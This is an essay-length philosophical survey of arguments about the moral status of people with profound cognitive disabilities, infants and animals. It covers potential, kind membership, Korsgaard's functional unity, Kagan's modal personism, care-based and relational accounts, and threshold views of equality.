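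A defender could answer that belonging to a kind may raise an individual's status but never lower it. That is consistent but needs a reason, and "because it is her nature" can't be the reason, since it would equally justify lowering her status. The defender might also say that punishment depends on what an individual has done, whereas protection does not. This is a better answer, though original sin was not something the individual had done.

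The chimpanzee is a further problem for the account. While it can reason, it has full moral status because of its own capacities. Once the injury destroys that ability, its status depends on its kind, and because chimpanzees don't normally reason, it loses full moral status. A ten-year-old girl with the same injury would keep hers, even if the two had been equally able beforehand.

McMahan extended the story by supposing that the altered chimpanzees pass on their new genes and eventually outnumber the ordinary ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies this to moral status. Reasoning would now be normal for chimpanzees, so every ordinary chimpanzee would acquire full moral status, though nothing about it had changed. If the altered animals were instead counted as a new species, some of their descendants might be born with disabilities that left them with the minds of ordinary chimpanzees.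 Those descendants would have a full moral status that ordinary chimpanzees just like them lacked.

Lee and George's point about equality doesn't remove these problems. It gives them a good reason to look for a ground of moral status that all human beings have equally. But all human beings are equally human and equally mammals, so the point doesn't show that being human is the right ground.

Bauer and Svolba consider whether misfortune could explain why a being's kind matters morally. People think it a misfortune for a human being never to reason, but not for a mouse. The human being might have been able to reason if things had gone differently, while the mouse could not. Perhaps, then, we should give people who lack reason through misfortune the rights they would otherwise have had. Bauer and Svolba find something right in this, but reject it because it leaves open why the misfortune should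 matter morally. A painful experiment would hurt the mouse as much as a human being with similar capacities, and being unlucky doesn't seem to give anyone a claim to respect in the way that being able to feel or choose does.

They also examine a principle against exploiting misfortune, which forbids using someone in any way that would have been wrong if the misfortune had not happened. They imagine an official who says that cognitive disabilities are a great tragedy, but that we should make the best of a bad situation by testing drugs on the people who have them. The suggestion is abominable, but the official has already admitted the misfortune, so our shock must come from believing that these people have rights anyway.

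The disability may not even be a misfortune in the relevant sense. McMahan argued in 1996 that someone who never had the potential for higher capacities may be living well by the only standard that applies to her, as a dog may. He recognized that common sense disagrees. Grau argues in *McMahan on Speciesism and Deprivation* that McMahan's own theory of deprivation leaves more room for species than he admits, because it already allows some comparison with others. If Grau is right, we may be correct to think that Clara is deprived and the dog is not, but Bauer and Svolba's question would remain.

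### Built to reason

In her 2004 lecture, Korsgaard said that her claim that infants and people with cognitive disabilities are rational beings needed a defense, but she did not give one. She defended it in the book that followed, which she summarized for a symposium in *Précis of fellow creatures* (Korsgaard, 2022).

She first objects that an infant is a human being at an early stage of life, not a separate kind of being. She thinks moral standing belongs to the subject of the whole life rather than to a stage of it. If that is right, a newborn's current inability to reason does not affect his standing, roughly as being asleep does not affect a person's citizenship.

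Korsgaard's second point concerns people who will never reason, or who have stopped. An object, she says, is a "functional unity, not a collection of properties". A car whose engine has failed does not become a cart. A cart works well without an engine because its builder designed it for a horse to pull, whereas the car is a machine that should move in a certain way and can't. Similarly, an ordinary dog makes its choices without reasoning and lives well. A human being who can't reason hasn't acquired another way of living that suits her as the dog's way suits the dog. Korsgaard calls such a person defective, which is an unfortunate word, and in her book she says that such people are "defectively rational" rather than non-rational.

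This account is about how one individual's parts and abilities fit together and doesn't depend on belonging to a group, so McMahan's question about how the kind's abilities get into the individual doesn't arise in the same way. McMahan himself supplies some evidence for the account. He writes that animals have instincts that let them survive on their own, while people with the most severe cognitive disabilities depend entirely on others, and he credits Gauthier and Walter Feinberg with pressing this difference on him in conversation. But he thinks this dependence is bad only because other people may neglect them, and that it is no misfortune when carers meet their needs.

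Korsgaard's argument is convincing about newborns and fairly convincing about the man with the birth injury. A newborn's brain is already developing into one that reasons, and so was the man's until his injury. The argument is harder to apply to Clara if her disability is genetic. If her genes never contained the instructions for a reasoning brain, it is unclear in what sense she should function by reasoning. Korsgaard could reply that the rest of Clara's body fits the life of a creature that reasons, since her hands are suited to tools, her throat is suited to speech, and she took many years to grow up. But it seems odd that whether Clara has full moral status should depend partly on her hands. Korsgaard could say instead that Clara's parents were creatures who live by reasoning, but then her answer would depend on ancestry, and McMahan's objections to the argument from kinds would apply.

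The altered chimpanzee raises a different doubt. Its designers gave it a mind that worked by reasoning, and Korsgaard holds that a damaged rational creature is still a rational creature. Yet after its injury it lives contentedly among other chimpanzees. The injury has in effect removed reason from an animal that still functions well without it, although Korsgaard says in her book that reason can't simply be subtracted from a human being. She might reply that this was possible only because the geneticists had added reason to an animal that was complete without it. That would explain why the chimpanzee differs from a human being, but it would also suggest that the chimpanzee never really became a rational creature in her sense, even in the years when it weighed its reasons as carefully as a child does.

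The answer matters less for Korsgaard than for most philosophers, because she already includes all sentient beings. She thinks we have no point of view from which to rank them, since things matter only *to* someone. Her reply to the argument from marginal cases therefore does not put Clara above a chimpanzee, and she concludes that nobody should use animals in scientific experiments. A stricter Kantian who wants to deny animals moral status can borrow the reply, but needs a separate reason to think that a rational creature who can't reason matters more than a creature that was never meant to reason.

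### What might have been

In *What's wrong with speciesism?* (2016), the American philosopher Shelly Kagan offers an account that covers the injured man more directly. Kagan had long accepted Singer's charge that people unjustifiably favor their own species, but then began to doubt it. He suggests that most people aren't really speciesists, and that they think an individual has a higher moral status if she is a person, or if she *could* have been one. He calls this view modal personism, because philosophers use "modal" for facts about what is possible or necessary. Kagan says he is not confident that anyone can defend it adequately.

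If a midwife had acted a few minutes sooner, the man with the birth injury would have grown up to read novels and hold a job. Nothing similar is true of an ordinary chimpanzee. In Kagan's later work, the fact that someone could have developed this way raises the moral status they already have through their own capacities, and a newborn's potential does the same. An embryo has no such capacities yet, so it has no status to raise. Kagan also doesn't claim in this later work that everyone whose status rises in this way becomes the equal of an ordinary adult.

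The view doesn't clearly cover Clara. McMahan holds that, in at least some cases, the genetic changes needed to give someone ordinary capacities would have produced a different individual. If Clara's disability is genetic, then perhaps she could never have been able to reason, because the necessary changes would have given her parents a different daughter. In *On 'Modal Personism'* (2015), his reply to Kagan, McMahan accepts that the same person can survive in a severely impaired condition, but rejects the idea that a person could have come into existence with an organism that never had the genes for a brain that could support a person's mental life.

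On this view, two women might live in the same house and have the same abilities and pleasures, yet one would have a higher status because an infection, rather than a mutation, caused her disability. Doctors often never find the cause, and in those cases the staff who care for the women would not know which of them had the higher status.

The American philosopher David DeGrazia denies that what an individual might have been affects his moral status, even when he is clearly the same individual. He compares the injured man to a football kicker, who gets no points for a field goal that he missed but might have made. According to BioEdge, a bioethics news site, DeGrazia accepts that we may reasonably regret that a human being who would have been a person "if not for some improbable accident" is not one, but doubts that this is a reason to give him a higher moral status.

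The comparison is not decisive, because the rules of football award points for success and moral status need not work like a score. But it does mean Kagan has to explain why a lost possibility should count. He hoped to "go beyond the mere appeal to brute intuition", and *Pessimism About Motivating Modal Personism* doubts that he can. *Moral Status, Luck, and Modal Capacities* (2021) argues that the most natural way to justify his theory faces serious challenges. It also suggests that people's intuitions may give less support than they seem to for his claim that an equally severe harm is worse for a human being than for a dog or a cow.

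An appeal to luck doesn't seem to support treating a bad delivery differently from a bad mutation. If it is unfair to let a bad accident lower someone's status, a thought similar to Rawls's about fortuitous circumstances, it seems at least as unfair to let a bad mutation do so. The appeal also assumes that the accident would otherwise have lowered the man's status, which someone who bases status on sentience would deny.

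Bauer and Svolba appeal instead to the possibility that *we* might have been in Clara's position. They imagine self-interested parties behind a veil of ignorance who extend rights to everyone in whom they can recognize themselves. An Egyptian pharaoh, for example, can look at a slave and think that he would have been one had he been born into another family. If the parties can think the same about Clara, they have a self-interested reason to protect her, which Kagan's account lacks. But a pharaoh raised as a slave would still be the same man, and it is doubtful that anyone who now reasons could have had Clara's genes and still been the same person. Bauer and Svolba allow a looser kind of recognition, which requires only imagining living another's life, even if the details are wrong. They say people can't imagine being a cat in this way. But someone who can imagine a life with very little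 thought or language may find a chimpanzee's life no harder to imagine than Clara's.

Singer's reply to Kagan, *Why Speciesism is Wrong* (2016), describes Kagan's suggestion as the view that someone's interests count more if she belongs to a species whose typical adults are persons. Singer agrees that this is not speciesism, but notes that natural-law philosophers commonly defend it and that others have written a good deal against it. If his description is right, Kagan's view is the argument from kinds, which includes Clara but faces McMahan's objections. Kagan's later work treats status as depending on individual features, so there he can't rely on the species of someone who could never have been a person herself.

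On the individual version, the altered chimpanzee has a higher status than its companion, because it could have been something like a person and in fact was one. Now suppose the scientists had two infant chimpanzees and tossed a coin to decide which one's brain to enhance by surgery. The one that lost the toss could have had the mind of a ten-year-old child, so this version seems to imply that it has a higher status than a chimpanzee in a forest that no scientist has ever seen. Hardly anyone will believe this. Kagan could say that only natural possibilities count, but the human lives he wants to include also depend on what doctors could have done. McMahan had already rejected a similar account of misfortune for a similar reason. If we count every improvement an individual could in principle have received, then every animal is unfortunate not to have been a person, and the rest of us are unfortunate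 not to have been cleverer.

The man with the birth injury and the altered chimpanzee have lost much the same thing. If potential, genes or possibility matters, then either both have the higher status or neither does. Only the argument from kinds clearly gives the man a higher status than the chimpanzee, and it does so because of their species. The table shows whether each account gives a being a higher status, through some connection with reason, than an ordinary animal with the same present capacities.

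| | Potential | Genetic basis | Kind | Functional unity | Possibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newborn | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Embryo | Yes, unless it must also have desires | Yes | Yes | Unclear | No, in Kagan's later version |
| Person with a genetic profound disability | No | Only if the genes for reasoning are intact | Yes | Yes, according to Korsgaard | No, if other genes would have made someone else |
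| Person disabled by a birth injury | No, unless lost potential counts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ordinary chimpanzee | No, unless artificial enhancement counts | No | No | No, though Korsgaard gives it moral standing | No, unless artificial enhancement counts |
| Altered chimpanzee after brain damage | No, unless lost potential counts | Yes | No, unless it belongs to a new kind | Unclear | Yes |

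## Caring, upbringing and human fellowship as grounds

Clara may never weigh a reason, but she may love her father and miss him when he goes away. Philosophers who appeal to potential, genes or membership of a rational kind try to connect her with an ability to reason that she does not have. Others appeal to what she can feel, to how people raise and care for her, or to the fact that she is human. Some of them still believe that reason gives people their moral status and try to show that she has a share in it, while others think moral status has a different basis.

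### The capacity to care

In 2007 the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska proposed that anyone who can care about something has full moral status. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she treats this capacity as sufficient but perhaps not necessary. Caring in her sense is more than wanting. A man who wants a sandwich stops wanting it once he has eaten, and may forget about it if the phone rings. If he cares about his garden, he is pleased when it does well, worries during a drought and grieves if someone paves it over. These feelings are connected over time because they all concern the same thing, which is important to him.

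Packard, in *Marginal Agents Catalysts for Moral Discovery*, discusses Jaworska's example of Mrs. Rogoff, an old woman with dementia who wants to stay in charge of her kitchen. Missing her favorite television program would have been a small loss, but her wish to run the kitchen came from something she cared about deeply. Her caregiver, Fran, saw that she should respect that wish as far as she reasonably could.

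Jaworska's test includes people whom Kant's or Rawls's might leave out. Mrs. Rogoff may no longer be able to plan her life, and a three-year-old who tries to comfort her crying brother cannot yet assess a principle, but both can care. Many people with severe cognitive disabilities are devoted to particular people. The test does not help a newborn, who wants milk and warmth but does not yet seem to care about anything in this sense, or Clara, if she has only passing wants.

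Jaworska requires a sophisticated emotional capacity where Kant required an intellectual one, but both base a being's full moral status on what its own mind can do. She still has to say which animals can care. *Five Theses About Caring* argues that some animals can, and that caring is a kind of valuing that can't be reduced to belief, desire or emotion. A dog that searches for weeks for a dead companion seems to be doing more than wanting something. Jaworska could require the dog to *think* of its companion as important, but then the three-year-old might not meet the requirement either.

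Philosophers have also proposed basing moral status on the capacity to communicate, or to give and receive love. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on disability notes that such proposals still exclude some human beings and may include some animals.

### Learning by being raised

Tannenbaum and Jaworska (2014), in *Person-Rearing Relationships as a Key to Higher Moral Status*, ask why a baby should have a higher moral status than a dog with comparable mental abilities. Their answer starts from how people learn. A girl at her first piano lesson reads three notes and finds the keys one by one. She is doing an incomplete version of what pianists do, rather than playing badly, because she presses the keys as part of learning to play.

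Suppose a father smiles at his baby, waits for the baby to smile back, and smiles again. By himself, the baby can do little more than a puppy. But his father is raising him to become someone who reasons, and the game is an early step. Tannenbaum and Jaworska conclude that the baby is already, in an incomplete form, following a rule and so reasoning about what to do. They argue that if the complete activity raises a being's moral status, the capacity for the incomplete one should too.

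It must be reasonable for the father to have the goal of raising a reasoner, and what the baby does must be a feasible means to that goal.

The father of a cognitively disabled child may know that she will never reason, so he can't reasonably make that his goal. But anyone who raises a child has to seek her flourishing, and Tannenbaum and Jaworska think that human flourishing includes the development of reason. The father can therefore still use reason as a standard for deciding what to try next. He might teach his daughter to choose between two drinks, since choosing for herself is closer to reasoning about what to do than having someone else choose for her. Her choice is then an incomplete form of reasoning.

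A woman who trains a puppy to sit and wait for its food is teaching it something that resembles self-control. But a dog can flourish fully without reasoning, so she has no cause to use reason as her standard, and it would normally be unreasonable for her to aim at teaching the puppy to reason. Even if unusual circumstances made that aim reasonable, nothing the puppy does would be a feasible step toward it.

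The baby's status depends on being able to take part in such an upbringing, whether or not anyone provides it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to a man who is able to play squash even when he has no opponent. The newborn in the railway station therefore qualifies, as does the man in the institution whom nobody visits, if he could respond to someone who tried to teach him.

The account leaves out infants with anencephaly, early fetuses, and people with some consciousness who cannot copy any such activity even in the most rudimentary way. The last group may include Clara, though it is hard to be sure, for the reasons Kittay gave against McMahan. The encyclopedia's entry on disability also suggests that talking to people as if they could answer may help them learn to respond. So nobody could reasonably say that Clara cannot take part until people had tried talking to her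 this way for a long time.

The account also doesn't establish how high the baby's status is. It gives him a higher status than the dog's, but according to the encyclopedia, this may fall short of full moral status.

One difficulty with the piano comparison is that the girl usually wants to learn, whereas the baby has no such goal. Her wish to learn is part of why her clumsy notes count as playing. The baby smiles because his father smiled, and only his father plans to turn him into a reasoner. Even if another person's reasonable plan can change what the baby is doing, it is not obvious why this should make *him* matter more.

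In *The Problem with Person-Rearing Accounts of Moral Status*, Timmerman and Fischer (2019) object to these accounts with the case of Anomaly, a girl who has human parents but a large mutation that makes her, genetically, the first member of a new species. She looks human, but her mind will never develop beyond that of an average two-year-old. If flourishing depends on what is normal for one's species, Anomaly doesn't need reason in order to flourish. Her parents then have no ground for using reason as a standard, so she has a lower status than a disabled human girl with the same mind, which hardly anyone will accept.

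If Anomaly is human because she looks human, then appearance decides her status. If she is human because her parents are, then a puppy born to a woman by some fluke would be human too. One could also say that her parents may use reason as a standard simply because parents ought to. Timmerman and Fischer answer that someone might then have a duty to raise a dog that way, perhaps because a beloved but delusional relative asked for it on her deathbed. This objection is weaker, since Tannenbaum and Jaworska also require the dog's behavior to be a feasible means to the goal. But they relax that condition for disabled children, who need only make progress toward the next best thing, and it isn't clear why a dog couldn't do that.

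The other option is to measure flourishing by an individual's own genetic potential. This separates the man with the birth injury, who once had the potential to reason, from Clara, whose genes may never have given her that potential. Timmerman and Fischer doubt that the difference matters. In their example, a scientist edits the genes of a puppy called Briefly so that he would grow up to reason, then changes them back an hour later, and he grows into an ordinary dog. They ask why lost potential should raise a child's status if an hour of potential doesn't raise Briefly's.

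One might answer that the child had the potential naturally, or for longer. Neither answer solves the general problem that the account works only if human beings who will never reason are still supposed to reason. The argument from kinds and Korsgaard's account had trouble with the same claim.

### Some mother's child

Eva Kittay starts from the fact that everyone alive was once helpless and survived because somebody fed and protected them. In *Love's Labor* (1999), she recalls that her mother would serve the family dinner, then sit down to eat and remark that she too was a mother's child. Kittay thinks the remark expresses a claim to equality. She bases equality on a relation everyone has, that of being some mother's child, rather than on the usual basis, something each person has separately, such as reason. "Mother" here means whoever does the work of mothering, including men and adoptive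 parents.

On her view, this relation matters because mothering a child involves treating him as worth the trouble long before he can do anything to deserve it. To treat the child as worthless is to treat the mother's work and love as a mistake. When we respect someone as a mother's child, we also honor the person who cared for him. Clara and the judge who decides her case have the same claim on this basis.

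Kittay also argues that societies should support carers, who often can't earn a living or defend their own interests as well as others can. Her model is the *doula*, a woman who looks after a new mother so that the mother can look after her baby. Rawls's assumption of full cooperation leaves out much of the work of care, as well as the people who depend on it.

In *Learning from My Daughter* (2019), Kittay adds that care aims at the other person's flourishing and is not complete until that person takes it up. A carer who feeds someone in a way that frightens him has worked hard but hasn't yet cared for him. Even if Clara never reasons, she has a part in her own care because she can accept or refuse what another person offers. Kittay also writes that her daughter Sesha's love of music and people helped persuade her that a life can be very good without the abilities philosophers value.

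Kittay grounds moral status in being a mother's child rather than in reason, but a puppy can also stand in that relation. It has a biological mother, and if the relation is social, a woman who bottle-feeds an orphaned puppy every two hours has also treated it as worth the trouble. McMahan quotes the philosopher George Pitcher, who called the two dogs he and his partner adopted "our surrogate children" and said his concern for them was as strong as a devoted father's for his child.

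Kittay can reply that being someone's child is a position in human social life, with a history, duties and expectations that no pet has. This is true of most children, but it is harder to explain why that position should protect someone who can't understand it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Bonnie Steinbock makes the more cautious claim that being someone's child strengthens the status a conscious being already has, so an infant with anencephaly does not acquire rights by having parents.

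*The Value of Relationships*, on the IACL-AIDC Blog, makes a general case for Kittay's approach. It argues that moral status arises from relationships, and that people debating the rights of animals and humans consider only individual attributes or species membership. On this view, a much-loved dog could have moral status as easily as a child. The view also leaves unclear the status of the man in the institution, whose present relationships are poor because other people have neglected him. Kittay can at least say that he was somebody's child in his first week, and that later neglect doesn't change this.

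### How people come to reason

Alasdair MacIntyre, a Scottish philosopher, accepts that reason matters but denies that anyone acquires it alone. In *Dependent Rational Animals* (1999) he complains that moral philosophers write as if people were always healthy adults. A baby begins with wants, and to become what MacIntyre calls an independent practical reasoner, she must learn to stand back from a want and ask whether satisfying it would be good for her, to imagine different futures, and to correct her judgments when others show her she was wrong. She learns all this from parents and teachers, and she will need other people again when she is ill or old.

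Parents' care has to be unconditional if it is to teach children to reason. A child who had to earn her parents' protection by showing promise would be too anxious to please them to learn to think for herself. Parents also can't know at the start whether their child will ever reason, so their commitment has to cover children who turn out to be severely disabled. MacIntyre takes the parents of such children as a model for all parents.

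This changes the position of Ana, who entered Gauthier's bargain able to produce 10 units on her own. She could do so only because people fed her, taught her to speak and sat up with her when she was sick. She received this care before she could agree to anything, and she usually can't repay it to the same people in the same amount. MacIntyre thinks she owes care to whoever needs it, including people who will give nothing back. On his view, Clara's need gives Ana a reason to help, even though Ana would gain nothing from a bargain with her.

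This argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks people owe only what they have agreed to. It is less clear that it shows why Clara matters for her own sake, since a man who inherits a debt may owe money to a stranger without thinking the stranger has any special standing. MacIntyre adds that when we meet someone with a grave disability, we should recognize that this could have happened to us, but it is doubtful that a genetic disability could have.

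He also doesn't think the gap between humans and animals is very large. He argues at length that dolphins act for reasons, and that human beings remain animals after they learn to speak. Someone who accepts his argument could give some animals considerable protection, since they too may depend on us and live among us.

### Being human as a reason in itself

The American philosopher Cora Diamond rejects the search for a ground of moral status. She works in the tradition of Ludwig Wittgenstein, who held that we understand words through the practices in which we use them. Diamond notes that we don't eat our dead, even when someone dies in an accident and the meat is good. We give a baby a name and hold a funeral if she dies, but nobody has to do so for a puppy. We don't arrive at these practices by first discovering that human beings have a certain capacity. Children learn what a human being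 is partly by learning these practices. Diamond says that we learn the difference between humans and animals by sitting down to meals where "we are around the table and they are on it."

On this view, someone who understands the term "human being" already knows that people are not to be used as meat, so the term is not just a biological label from which a moral conclusion has to be drawn. Asking what entitles Clara to this protection therefore misunderstands what people mean when they call her human. Diamond does not think this settles every question about animals in our favor. She thinks animals can be our fellow creatures too, and that a person can see this and stop eating them without first comparing their minds with ours.

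Diamond argues that a severely disabled person can have a human life to lead without exercising distinctively human capacities. If he lives without reason, that is still his human life, though it may be a terrible one. She adds that someone may be touched by his response to music and feel that they share something with him.

McMahan finds this unhelpful. His dog doesn't reason either, and Diamond would not say that the dog has a human life with a terrible deprivation. He asks what the difference is if it isn't biological. The response to music also seems to be the kind of individual characteristic that he thinks relevant, and it would be moving in a dog too.

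Diamond could reply that McMahan is again demanding a ground, which she refuses to give. His better objection is that concepts can carry the prejudices of the people who formed them. He recalls a story from the Greek historian Herodotus in which the Persian king Darius summoned some Greeks, who burned their dead, and some Callatians, who ate their dead fathers. Each group was horrified by the other's practice. Both respected their dead but neither thought it had to respect dead animals, which partly supports Diamond. But many societies also saw no reason to respect the corpses of other tribes. If a shared practice could wrongly exclude other tribes, the fact that ours excludes other species doesn't show that it should.

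The British philosopher Stephen Mulhall says that seeing someone as human means seeing her as a fellow creature whose body places her in a common life with language and culture. He counts people who will never take part in that life as fellow creatures too, because what prevents them is a misfortune that can happen to human beings.

McMahan replies that if participation means sharing language and culture, Clara does not participate. If some simpler kind of participation is enough, a guide dog that is loyal to its owner and steers him through traffic participates more than she does. He suggests that some psychopaths, who can barely imagine what other people feel, may take less part in the common life than many animals do. He also considers the idea that Clara belongs because people treat her as belonging. In that case, the disabled people whom earlier generations shut away in institutions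 would have had a weaker claim while they were there. The view would then excuse their neglect, and it would most threaten people who are already neglected.

Bernard Williams, a British philosopher, defended partiality for human beings in a lecture called *The Human Prejudice*, published in 2006 after his death. He thought the universe has no point of view, and that there is no neutral place from which to rank the world's inhabitants, though people who say that rational beings matter most, or that all suffering counts equally, may imagine they have found one. In his view, human beings value reason and self-awareness because of their own concerns, so there is nothing odd in their caring about one another for being human.

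Williams seems right that nobody can judge without using human concepts, but it doesn't follow that humans have to be the main objects of concern. A man can only see with his own eyes, but he can still see that somebody else is hurt. Williams also needs the claim that partiality for human beings is reasonable, and whether it is depends on the kind of partiality.

### What a Martian would owe

Scanlon's tie of birth gives a Martian no reason to respect Clara. Jaworska's capacity to care does better at explaining why a Martian should respect someone, as does the capacity that she and Tannenbaum describe. A Martian would owe Mrs. Rogoff respect because of her capacity to care, though he might need help to notice it.

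Kittay's account has the same problem as the tie of birth, because a stranger is not Clara's mother. Kittay's natural reply is that the stranger can reason by analogy. He was someone's child, and perhaps has a child himself, so he can see that Clara is to her mother what he was to his. A Martian who grew up in a family could see this too.

The stranger has learned only that Clara's mother has a reason to love her and that he ought not to injure someone her mother loves. This is a duty to the mother, like your neighbor's duty to you not to kick your dog. If Kittay says that the mother's love also reveals something in Clara worth loving, the stranger has a reason that concerns Clara herself. But then the mother's relation to Clara is how we find out about Clara's moral status, and the ground of that status is something else.

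MacIntyre's argument applies more easily to human strangers, because nearly everyone owes a debt for past care, and he thinks people should respond to urgent need even outside their own community. It would not apply to a Martian who hatched fully able to reason, because he would have received no care and so would owe nothing, even though he might do Clara more harm than anybody else.

Diamond and Williams can accept the limit. McMahan himself remarks that it makes no difference in practice, since only human beings are moral agents as far as we know. But if Martians arrived and used orphaned infants in vaccine research, under careful rules much like ours for monkeys, we would fight them. If being human matters only to human beings, the only reason we could give them to stop would be that they were hurting *us*. Yet most people would think that they were wronging the infants.

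Williams discussed a related case in which wise and fair-minded aliens conclude that the universe would be better without human beings. He thought that a person who agreed with them and helped them would be a sort of traitor, and that the important question would be which side that person was on. Most people may react the same way. But siding with human beings to resist their destruction is different from justifying that loyalty when they are the stronger party.

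### Fellowship and race

Singer replied to Williams that people have asked the same question in wars and ethnic conflicts to make those who doubt the cause look disloyal, and that asking it puts the division between us and them ahead of what is right. Singer thinks that if "he is one of us" is no excuse for favoring white people, it is no excuse for favoring human beings.

Williams had anticipated the comparison with racism. He pointed out that racists have seldom given "he is white" as their whole reason. They made false claims about intelligence or character, which served to hide what they were doing. But almost everyone accepts "it's a human being" as a reason to pull a stranger out of a river, without any theory about what human beings can do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on disability, people appeal to common humanity when they *reject* racism. Similarly,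 according to the Philosophical Salon's *How do we define what is human and what is not?*, understanding why being human matters should help people fight other biases as well as those about cognitive disability.

These differences are real, but they are mostly in how people argue. Some racists have appealed to blood alone, and their case would have been no better if everyone had accepted it. The appeal to humanity defeats racism because it includes people whom racists shut out, but it doesn't settle whether others, such as chimpanzees, are wrongly excluded.

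Mulhall's version also comes closer to racial preference than he would like. McMahan imagines a distant people whose language and customs are strange to him, many of whom have sickle-cell anemia, an inherited disease that he says he could not have had. If the claims of fellow creatures depend on how much of life we share and on whether their misfortunes could have been ours, these people have a weaker claim on him than his neighbors do. Mulhall would surely deny this. He could say that fellowship is all or nothing among human beings, but he also says that animals are our fellow creatures in a different, related sense, so he needs to explain why fellowship would come in degrees for animals but not among human beings.

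A defender of human fellowship could appeal to more than a biological label, since human beings have similar faces, gestures and ways of showing fear or affection, which people notice in each other across large differences in ability. In *The Ethics of Killing*, McMahan objected that nobody takes pride in being human, as people do in a nation. According to the encyclopedia's entry on disability, Williams answered that we have had nobody to compare ourselves with, and might feel differently if another advanced species appeared. The entry casts doubt on whether such feelings justify anything. If fellowship depended on what matters morally, we ought to feel more of it with a sensitive Martian than with an infant who responds to nobody.

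The philosopher Logi Gunnarsson appeals instead to benefits, suggesting that human beings can gain something from relationships with each other that they can't get any other way. This makes favoring human beings look less like favoring people of one's own color. But this argument would leave out human beings who can't gain anything from company, and pet dogs also seem to get something special from living with people.

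Even if human fellowship resembles a family bond, it is not clear that this would justify the committee's decision about the hepatitis trial. A father may pay for his own daughter's music lessons and not for other children's, but he may not take a kidney from a neighbor's child to save his daughter. Being related to someone usually gives us a reason to do more for her, within limits set by what we owe to everyone else. Human fellowship might therefore explain why we should build Clara a better home than we would build for a chimpanzee. To explain why researchers may infect and kill the chimpanzee, the committee would need to show that the animal has no strong claim of its own, and the fact that Clara is one of us is not evidence of that.

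## Whether more reason means more status

The committee could appeal to reason again and say that the chimpanzee has a weaker claim not to be killed than any person because it reasons less well. But people also differ in how well they reason. Suppose Ana thinks carefully about her choices and sees through bad arguments, while Ben acts on impulse and believes whatever he heard last. If the chimpanzee's claim is weaker than Ben's because it reasons less well, then Ben's claim should apparently be weaker than Ana's.

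Almost everyone who bases full moral status on reason denies that more reason means more status. They say that everyone above a certain threshold has the same status. They then have to explain why differences in reason matter so much below the threshold and not at all above it.

### Points inside a circle

Rawls answered with what he called a range property, which is a property that everything within a certain range has equally. Being inside a circle is an example. If a circle has a radius of ten inches, a point two inches from the center and a point nine inches from it are both inside, and neither is more inside than the other.

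Rawls thought that being a moral person works the same way, so having more of the two moral powers doesn't strengthen anyone's claim to justice. If Ana is unusually fair-minded, she might make a good judge and receive the benefits of the job, but her basic rights are the same as Ben's.

Under many ordinary rules, people who exceed a threshold get no more than people who just meet it. A driver who passed the test without a fault has the same license as one who barely passed, and a citizen who has studied every candidate gets one vote like everybody else.

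The circle shows that equal status is compatible with unequal abilities. It doesn't show that people in fact have equal status, because one can draw a circle around almost anything. An elitist could draw a smaller one around only people with university degrees and declare them all equals. Rawls needs a reason to think that status depends on being inside his circle and not on how close one is to the center.

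### Arneson's challenge

The American philosopher Richard Arneson argued in 1999 that if a capacity is valuable enough to give a being its status, it seems that having more of it should give a higher status. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Arneson also thinks that if two beings have the same capacity and only one ever uses it, that one has the higher status.

Arneson imagines a being with very little brain power that sets itself an end three times in its life, once a decade, and the end is always to have lunch now. It passes any test that requires only the ability to set ends, yet hardly anyone would call it the equal of an ordinary adult. A Kantian could raise the threshold to exclude it, but she would then be admitting that the amount of the capacity matters.

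She might reply that the amount of reason matters only up to a threshold. She then has to say what a being gains by reaching it. One candidate is accountability. The philosopher Allen Buchanan bases moral status on the capacity to hold one another accountable by giving reasons and responding to them. If what matters is that Ben can answer when asked why he did something, giving better answers doesn't put Ana in a different relation to other people. This is a better reply than the circle alone, because it identifies something that reason makes possible. But accountability also comes in degrees. A six-year-old can answer for hitting her brother but not for signing a contract, and nobody concludes that she has only part of a right to life.

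Philosophers who base status on something other than reason have a similar problem. Relationships, for example, vary in closeness, and a child takes a more active part in one than a fetus does. Anyone who thinks there are two routes to full moral status, being human and having certain capacities, must also explain why qualifying by both, as Ana does and Clara doesn't, gives no higher status. Perhaps the second route adds nothing, just as a second key to the front door gets nobody further into a house, but this again assumes that status has no degrees above the threshold.

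A philosopher could instead hold that moral status rises with reason at every level. This avoids sudden jumps in status and explains why a chimpanzee might rank above a chicken. But it would also give a woman a stronger right not to be killed than her less intelligent sister, and it would rank a newborn near the bottom.

### Respect that refuses to measure

In a 2011 paper, *Respect and the Basis of Equality*, the British political philosopher Ian Carter proposed a reason for ignoring differences above the threshold. He argued that respecting someone as a person includes refusing to rate the abilities that make her a person. He called this opacity respect, because we treat her as if we couldn't see inside her.

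Suppose a city tested how well each adult reasons and gave high scorers more time to speak at public meetings. Even if the tests were accurate, low scorers could object that the city had no right to measure them. Carter's claim is about relations in which people should deal with each other as equals, above all the relation between citizens and the state. He doesn't object to every assessment, since a teacher has to mark essays and a doctor has to check a patient's memory after a stroke.

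One might object that this shows only that people should ignore differences in status, not that there are none. A good host hides which guests he likes best, but he still has favorites. It seems right to answer, as Carter could, that moral status consists of reasons to treat a being in certain ways, so a difference that nobody may act on is not a difference in status.

His proposal does much less for Clara. A being must have the minimum before anyone owes it opacity, so somebody has to check whether it does. Officials may not compare Ana's powers of reasoning with Ben's, but they may examine Clara's and decide that she falls short. People like Clara have the most to lose from being measured, and the proposal would protect them least. Carter could extend opacity to everyone whose mind is hard to test, but this would cover apes too, as the argument about the pearl does. If people instead owe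 opacity to all human beings whatever their capacities, it no longer depends on reason, and Carter would have to explain why we may examine a chimpanzee's mind.

### Where the threshold lies

Even if everyone above the threshold is equal, somebody has to say where it is, a problem that *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* examines. Suppose we could score the relevant capacity from 0 to 10 and the threshold were 5. A being that scored 4.9 would have a much lower status than one that scored 5, though their capacities would be almost the same. Nobody seems to have a good reason for choosing 5 over 4 or 6.

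Buchanan, Carter and others give the usual reply, which is that the threshold is vague but the vagueness does no harm. Most people would agree that three is too young to vote and that people should be able to vote by thirty. Legislators have to pick an age in between, perhaps from sixteen to twenty-one. In the same way, some beings may clearly have full moral status, others may clearly lack it, and a few may fall in between.

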